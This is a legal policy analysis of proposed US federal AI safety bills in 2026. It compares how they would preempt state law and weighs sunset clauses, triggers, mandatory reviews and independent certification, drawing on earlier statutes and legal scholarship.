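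On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, stressed that it would let Utah and other states write their own safeguards. Senator Adam Schiff followed with the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). He had argued that Congress failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

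*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws. The table lists them alongside the two earlier proposals.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Main federal controls |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Overrides laws specifically on model development for three years | Safety frameworks, disclosure and audits, also for three years |
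| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bars new obligations in three subjects, with no end date | Frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Independent verifiers and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act draft, November 2026 | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and a power to block release |
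| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Independent verifiers, and federal approval before any release |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its regulator could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources they put into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

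Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Secretary of Commerce could order emergency halts almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main safety standards would take effect in mid-2028. Hashim and his colleagues report that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. This delay does less harm in a bill that sets a floor than it would in one that overrides state laws early, because states could keep and strengthen their own rules while federal officials prepared theirs.

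A federal licensing law meant as a floor would still need an explicit savings clause for stricter state rules. Without one, a developer with federal approval under the MONITOR Act might claim conflict preemption, on the ground that a state that blocked its model was obstructing federal policy.

The three bills also offer developers less. Bullock had expected companies to accept federal safety duties in exchange for relief from state law, but the bills leave out that relief. Sponsors may hope that public alarm will make up for its absence, and Schiff wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". But companies that ask for regulation usually want one set of rules, and these bills would add federal duties to the state ones.

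Maloy was the only Republican behind any of the three bills in early December. Democrats will control Congress from January, but to pass a bill they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. Trump asked for a broad override of state law in his March framework. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will die, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

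## Which designs suit rules against catastrophic harm

Because President Trump has asked for a broad override of state law, an AI bill he would sign may contain one. Congress would then have to decide when the override starts and whether it ends. The older laws give some idea of the effects of each choice, although only the chemical plant programme was mainly meant to prevent mass casualties.

### How the earlier laws compare

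The renewals in this table include stopgaps of a few days or weeks.

| Law | What switched it on | What could expire | Position if Congress did nothing | Renewals | Lapses | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety, 1966 | A federal standard "in effect" | Nothing | State law stands until a standard exists | None needed | None | States could set truck stopping distances for some 17 years after a court suspended the federal ones |
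| Toxic chemicals, 2016 | The EPA publishing the scope of its review | The pause on new state rules | States may legislate again | None | None | The pause ended for 20 chemicals with no federal decision |
| Credit reporting, 1996 | The amendments taking effect | The override, but only for new and stricter state laws | Federal duties plus new state laws | None | None | Permanent since 2003 |
| Internet tax ban, 1998 | Enactment | The override | State taxes | 8 | 2 | Permanent since 2016 |
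| Spaceflight learning period, 2004 | Enactment | The ban on most federal passenger safety rules | The FAA may write rules | 7 | None | In force until 2028 |
| Patriot Act powers, 2001 | Enactment | Surveillance powers | The law of October 2001 | 9 | 2 | Most became permanent, and three expired in 2020 |
| Section 702, 2008 | Enactment | The programme and some safeguards | A court order for each target, once existing approvals end | 7 | 1 | Expired in June 2026 |
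| Chemical plant security, 2006 | Enactment | Federal duties on plants | Voluntary measures and any state rules | Repeated | 1 | Expired in July 2023 |
| Cyber threat sharing, 2015 | Enactment | Legal protections and the override | Ordinary liability and state law | 3 | 2 | In force until 11 December |

The credit reporting override, the internet tax ban and the spaceflight ban each shielded an industry from new rules or taxes and had an end date, but all three are still in place. The chemical plant programme, the only one of these laws that put an end date on companies' safety duties, lapsed, and Congress has not revived it. Lobbying does not explain the lapse, because the large chemical companies wanted renewal. These few cases cannot establish a pattern, but they are a reason to be careful about attaching an end date to a safety duty.

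### A federal rule that arrives two years late

Consider a hypothetical law that orders an agency to write a testing rule for frontier developers within six months. The agency takes thirty. One state already has a testing law of its own, and Congress could have treated that law in three ways:

- A 36-month bar, which stops states from adopting or enforcing testing rules for three years from enactment.
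- A 12-month pause, which suspends state rules for a year and then lets them apply until the federal rule takes effect.
- A trigger, under which state law yields on the day the federal rule takes effect.

The gap, during which neither level of government has a rule in force, lasts until the federal rule arrives or the suspension of state law ends, whichever comes first. If the rule arrives in month *a* and the suspension ends in month *b*, the gap is min(*a*, *b*) months. Under the trigger, *b* is zero, so there is no gap.

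| Design | Gap if the rule arrives on time, in month 6 | Gap if it arrives in month 30 | Gap if it never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-month bar | 6 months | 30 months | 36 months |
| 12-month pause | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Trigger | None | None | None |

Under the 36-month bar, the public bears all the harm from the agency's delay. Under the pause, that harm lasts at most a year, however late the agency is.

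The zeros in the last row apply only where a state law exists. A state without one has no rule until its legislature passes a law, which can take two years where the legislature meets every other year. This matters less for frontier models than it did for chemical plants, because a test that one state requires covers a model sold nationwide. But people in other states would be relying on that state to keep its law.

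A pause does less harm if it blocks only enforcement, as the House's 2025 ban would have done, because legislatures can still pass laws that take effect when it ends. States have passed conditional laws before. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that in 2013 and 2014 Connecticut and Maine passed food labelling rules that would start only if enough other states passed similar ones. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have barred states from both adopting and enforcing the obligations it covered, so they could not have passed such laws in advance.

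The argument for a pause is that companies should not have to build compliance systems for a state rule that will soon be void. How much money a pause saves depends on what the state rule requires. CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including state bills, the European Union's code of practice and voluntary industry commitments. It repeatedly found the same four measures: a written safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. A developer that has done this work for California could reuse most of it for a federal rule, so a pause would save it little. The saving would be larger if states began to dictate how companies build their models.

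### Four ways a term can end

If the federal testing rule and an override of state testing laws are both in force when a three-year term runs out, the result depends on whether the end date covers the rule, the override, or both.

| What expires | Who is protected the next day | Who gains bargaining power as the date approaches | Can states enforce the displaced laws again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the override | Everyone the federal rule protects, with extra protection from stronger state laws | States and safety groups, because developers need the renewal | Yes, unless the clause says otherwise |
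| Only the federal duties | Nobody, apart from general law such as negligence | Developers, who can simply wait | No |
| Both | People whom state testing laws protect | Neither side clearly, since both lose something | Yes, on the same condition |
| Neither | Everyone the federal rule protects | Whichever side is happier with the existing text | No |

When only the override expires, how much state law comes back depends on the wording. If Congress wants California's existing law to revive, it should say that the override ends for all state laws, whatever their date. The credit reporting clause of 1996 covered only later laws, so Congress should not copy it. Congress should also specify whether a state may penalise a developer for something the override allowed at the time. Otherwise companies will ask for a savings clause, and a generous one could keep them exempt for years.

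Letting only the federal duties expire produces null preemption, the worst outcome for safety. Some companies might keep testing out of habit or to protect their reputations. *After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, argues that an expired law can still affect behaviour that never depended on enforcement. That offers some reassurance about inexpensive practices, such as publishing a safety framework, but much less about expensive ones, such as delaying a profitable release.

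The June 2026 draft proposed that the federal rule and its preemption of state law expire together. This would give safety groups little leverage, even though it looks even-handed, because if they blocked renewal to get a better federal rule, they would lose the one they had. Both sides would probably settle for an extension with no changes.

If neither part expires, anyone who wants a change has to get a bill through Congress. Developers would be content with that if the federal duties were light. A safety group might be too, if it had won strong duties and feared the next Congress.

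### What a short override is worth to a developer

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, offers a way to check whether a three-year override is the small concession that legislators sometimes take it to be. Suppose a law brings a company a benefit *v* every year, and the company values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the year before. A permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − δ) to the company. A law that lasts *n* years, with no chance of early repeal or renewal, is worth a share 1 − δⁿ of that amount.

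For a company that discounts each year by a tenth (δ = 0.9), a three-year override is worth 27 per cent of a permanent one, and a ten-year override 65 per cent, so a legislator who offers three years should expect far fewer concessions than one who offers permanence. But a frontier developer that believes the next few years will decide who leads the industry might use a δ of 0.6, which would make a three-year override worth 78 per cent of a permanent one. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest Congress could ask such developers for nearly as much in exchange for a short override as for a long one.

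The same timing should worry the states. If dangerous capabilities are likely to arrive within three years, a three-year override covers most of the period in which a state would have wanted to act. Expected renewals add to the problem, because a company that has seen the internet tax ban renewed will not assume that the override will end after three years.

### Whether an expiry date helps legislators learn

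Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks because legislators know more when they vote on renewal than they did at the first vote, and any exaggerated public alarm has had time to fade. He compares the method to venture capital, in which investors fund a start-up in stages so they can abandon it if the results disappoint.

Gersen also expected expiry dates to make lobbyists more honest, because they must return to the same legislators, who can punish them for misleading claims. His own case study did not support this. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers asked for federal help in covering terrorism losses, saying that terrorism, unlike earthquakes or hurricanes, was too new a risk for them to price. But in the 1980s about 300 insurance firms had formed a coalition, the Earthquake Project, to ask for similar help with natural disasters. Witnesses did not stress this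 at the hearings, which Gersen calls "something of an embarrassment" for this part of his theory. Congress made the insurance programme temporary, and in 2005 renewed it with somewhat higher thresholds and another end date. The expiry date therefore led to a modest revision, even though the insurers had not been especially candid.

Developers know much more about their own models than Congress does, so the same problem would arise with AI. An end date gives legislators an occasion to ask questions, but they also need a law that requires companies to answer. This is another reason to keep reporting duties in force when an override expires.

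Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, takes the opposite view and recommends a presumption against temporary laws. Most of her evidence comes from tax law, where a congressional committee's list of expiring provisions grew from 18 in 1990 to 251 in 2010. She argues that legislators like expiration dates because companies must keep returning with campaign contributions. When a staff member asked why the provisions were not permanent, a member of Congress replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" A lobbyist described telling clients they would be lucky to get even six months, then securing a year and looking like a hero. When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans wrote to ask for an extension instead.

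These examples are anecdotal, and a tax break is a more one-sided benefit than most overrides. But the mechanism requires only a small group that stands to lose a great deal on a known date, and frontier developers would be such a group. Legislators could use the leverage to get better safety rules, as some used it to help consumers in 2003, or to raise money for their own campaigns, and a sunset clause does not make them choose the safety rules.

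Kysar's other main point is that Congress can amend a permanent law whenever it learns something new. Her example is the ban on travel to the United States by foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and lifted in 2008 to reflect a new scientific consensus. But that correction took fifteen years, so the example arguably helps her opponents. She accepts that her presumption should be weaker for emergencies and experiments, and an early AI override has elements of both.

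States have tried expiry dates on a larger scale. From 1976, many set dates on which their agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them after a review. Gersen puts the number at half the states, while Romano (2014), in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, counts thirty-five legislatures, more than twenty of which kept some active form of review. She judges the reviews a success on balance because they closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved others. Kysar considers them a failure, and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought they had removed only trivial rules that would probably have gone anyway. The time and cost of the reviews put many states off.

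A 2025 statistical study by Jones and Quandt is more encouraging. Quandt's summary, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that end dates on agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, while end dates on individual rules helped only where legislators examined the rules seriously and were willing to let them lapse. Neither these gains nor the earlier reviews concerned disaster prevention, but the condition on individual rules is still useful. A threat of expiry works only if it is credible. Congress can credibly threaten to let an override of state law lapse while federal duties continue, because nobody becomes less safe the next day. If the safety duties themselves would expire, the threat is credible only if Congress is prepared to leave people unprotected.

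### Romano and Coffee on laws passed after a crisis

Congress may well write its AI safety law in a hurry, after an accident or the announcement of an alarming model. Two law professors, Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia, have long disagreed about whether laws written that way should expire. Their examples come from finance.

Romano thinks legislators cannot resist acting in a crisis, before anyone understands its causes, and that Congress is then slow to fix the resulting laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of corporate accounting scandals, imposed an expensive audit requirement on public companies, and Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the banking crisis, called for 400 new rules, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. A later draft, *The Crisis-Driven Politics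 of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano 2025), finds that major banking laws passed in a crisis do emerge from a distinctive political environment. Romano proposes that such laws expire after five or six years unless Congress re-enacts them. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (Romano and Levin) adds that markets keep innovating after a law is fixed, which can make the law less effective. The same could happen to AI laws, since AI developers innovate at least as fast.

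Coffee fears that the review would give the industry an opportunity. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Investors are scattered and badly organised, so financial firms usually get their way. A crisis briefly lets ambitious politicians organise the public and pass reforms, but then attention fades, agencies weaken the reforms and Congress eventually cuts them back. He calls preventing systemic risk, the danger that one failure brings down the whole financial system, a "political orphan". Even groups that normally represent investors may oppose limits on such risk, because they can reduce lending and jobs. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces the cycle back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. He thinks the flaws in crisis laws usually disappear quickly even without an expiry date.

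Romano answers that both sides are organised. Nine of the fifteen largest American political donors between 1989 and 2014 were unions, and only three were corporations. She also says Coffee contradicts himself, because a process that business has captured could not also correct a law's mistakes. That criticism seems unfair, because a bank's lobbying can remove both badly drafted rules and well-drafted ones that cost it money. Her stronger argument is that agencies already weaken laws in obscure proceedings, and that a public review in Congress would be harder for one group to control.

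Romano and Coffee were arguing about regulatory duties, but Congress also has little information when it decides to override state law. Romano's reasoning therefore supports an end date on the override, and so does Coffee's, though perhaps against his instincts. If companies regain their political advantage once public fear subsides, the law should be written so that inaction by Congress leaves people with more protection, and an expiring override does that. The two would still disagree about federal safety duties. Coffee's position is stronger where the harm is catastrophic, because a missing duty could allow an irreversible disaster, which is worse than the money an outdated duty wastes until Congress repeals it.

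### Why quiet years are weak evidence

A review after three or five years will usually take place without a catastrophe having occurred. That clean record would show little about whether a safety rule is needed, just as it does for chemical plants, though opponents will cite it as proof that the rule is unnecessary. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a testing rule cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Halving the danger would make the rule extremely valuable, yet it would raise the chance of three years without a disaster only from 94 per cent to 97 per cent. Legislators would have to wait almost 300 years for a clean record to be even twenty times as likely with the rule as without it.

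People also misjudge such risks in both directions. Gersen stresses overreaction, since vivid recent events make similar ones seem likelier than they are. Kysar replies that people often underreact, because they tolerate risks they already live with and weigh an immediate cost more heavily than a future disaster. When a hazard comes from an established product, as with lead, asbestos and cigarettes, the regulation can seem like the new threat. The two accounts may describe different moments. Legislators would probably do too little before an AI disaster and too much after one, so a review on a fixed date could come when they are prone to either mistake.

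Reviewers therefore need measures other than disasters. Romano wants Congress to write the criteria into the original law. For frontier AI, these might include how often auditors find that a company broke its own safety framework, how many serious incidents developers report, and whether independent testers can still get dangerous help from a model that is supposed to refuse it. Each measure has a weakness; reported incidents, for instance, may rise because the danger has grown or because developers are reporting more honestly.

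Differences between state laws will reveal less about what the rules achieve than they did with data breach notices. CSIS notes that Illinois requires outside evaluation, whereas legislators in California and New York removed that requirement before their bills became law. Comparing results across the three states would be difficult because the same few developers fall under all three laws, and a model evaluated to satisfy Illinois has been evaluated for users everywhere. The states can show that a requirement is workable, but probably not how much risk it removes.

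Advances in capabilities can also make a law outdated before its term ends. In July 2025 the administration's AI plan called for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation". In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. By June, eleven months after the plan, it had set up a voluntary scheme for early government access and barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Had Congress passed a three-year override in July 2025, based on what it knew then, two of the three years would have remained.

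Kysar thinks it is nearly impossible to choose the right length for a temporary law in advance, because the law should end when it starts to do more harm than good, and nobody can know when that will be. This is a reason to give an AI override a short term, two or three years at most, but not a reason to make it permanent, since permanence is also a guess about length.

### Four remedies and the objections to them

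**Letting only the override expire** keeps the federal duties in place as a floor and makes developers ask for the renewal. The expiry date would make planning only somewhat harder for developers, as with the partial sunset proposed for privacy law. A more serious problem is that Congress might renew the override by habit, in one line of a spending bill. The statute could require a separate vote, but as Kysar points out, Congress enforces its own procedural rules and can sidestep them when it likes. Expiry would also change little in a state that had no law ready. Even so, if Congress is too distracted or deadlocked to act, the override lapses and people have at least the protection they had before.

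**Automatic extension** would protect against the kind of accidental lapse that ended the chemical plant programme. The law could keep federal safety duties in force until Congress repeals or replaces them. Some of those duties will remain in force after they become outdated, which will cost companies money and possibly reduce safety, if staff spend their time on tests that no longer matter. Regular updates by the agency would reduce that problem.

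Extending the override automatically is much riskier, because it could make a temporary override permanent without a vote. A compromise would extend it a year at a time, as long as the federal rule was in effect and the agency had revised the rule within the past two years. Developers would then have a reason to want the agency to keep the rule up to date. But an agency that wanted to keep states from regulating could change a few words every second year and call it a revision, and a court might take more than a year to decide whether it was one. The chemicals law relied on similar pressure, and the EPA still missed every deadline for the twenty chemicals.

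Romano's proposal is the most developed version of **mandatory review**. A panel of independent experts, appointed by Congress and the president, would get information from companies and agencies and recommend whether Congress should repeal, revise or re-enact the law. A fee on the industry could pay for the panel's work. If the congressional committees did not act within a set time, the panel's recommendation would go to the floor as a bill.

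This would have prevented some, but not all, of the empty renewals in the table. Congress extended the spaceflight ban even after an independent study it had commissioned recommended letting the ban lapse, and a guaranteed vote can still fail to produce a majority. The panel could also be hard to staff, since many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. Review works better when combined with an expiring override, because the states then regain their powers if Congress ignores the panel.

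**Certification by someone other than the regulator** would determine when a federal rule begins to override state law. If the override begins as soon as an agency issues a rule, an agency that wants to displace state law can issue a weak one. Congress could instead require an independent body to certify that the federal rule protects people at least as well as the state laws it would replace. California's SB 53 already does something similar for incident reports, though the state itself decides whether a federal standard is good enough.

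Deciding which of two rules is stronger can be a matter of judgement. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a federal rule allowed a week but added yearly audits, reasonable certifiers could disagree about which was stronger. Developers would complain, fairly, that an unelected panel controlled national policy, and they would have to follow state law while the panel deliberated. Leaving the decision to the states would be worse for developers, because one state could withhold certification indefinitely. An arm of Congress such as the Government Accountability Office has the expertise to investigate, but giving it the power to put a law into effect could invite a constitutional challenge over the separation of powers.

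A president could also sabotage the process by leaving the panel's seats empty. Congress can protect the public by providing that state law stands until the panel issues a certificate. An administration that wanted to override state law would then have to fill the seats and give the panel a rule worth certifying.

The same panel could be allowed to withdraw its certificate if the federal rule no longer suited newer models, which would end the override early. Developers would lose much of the certainty an override is supposed to give them, so they would want narrow, measurable grounds for withdrawal. Computing power is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to what a model can do, while tests of dangerous capabilities are more relevant but easier to dispute.
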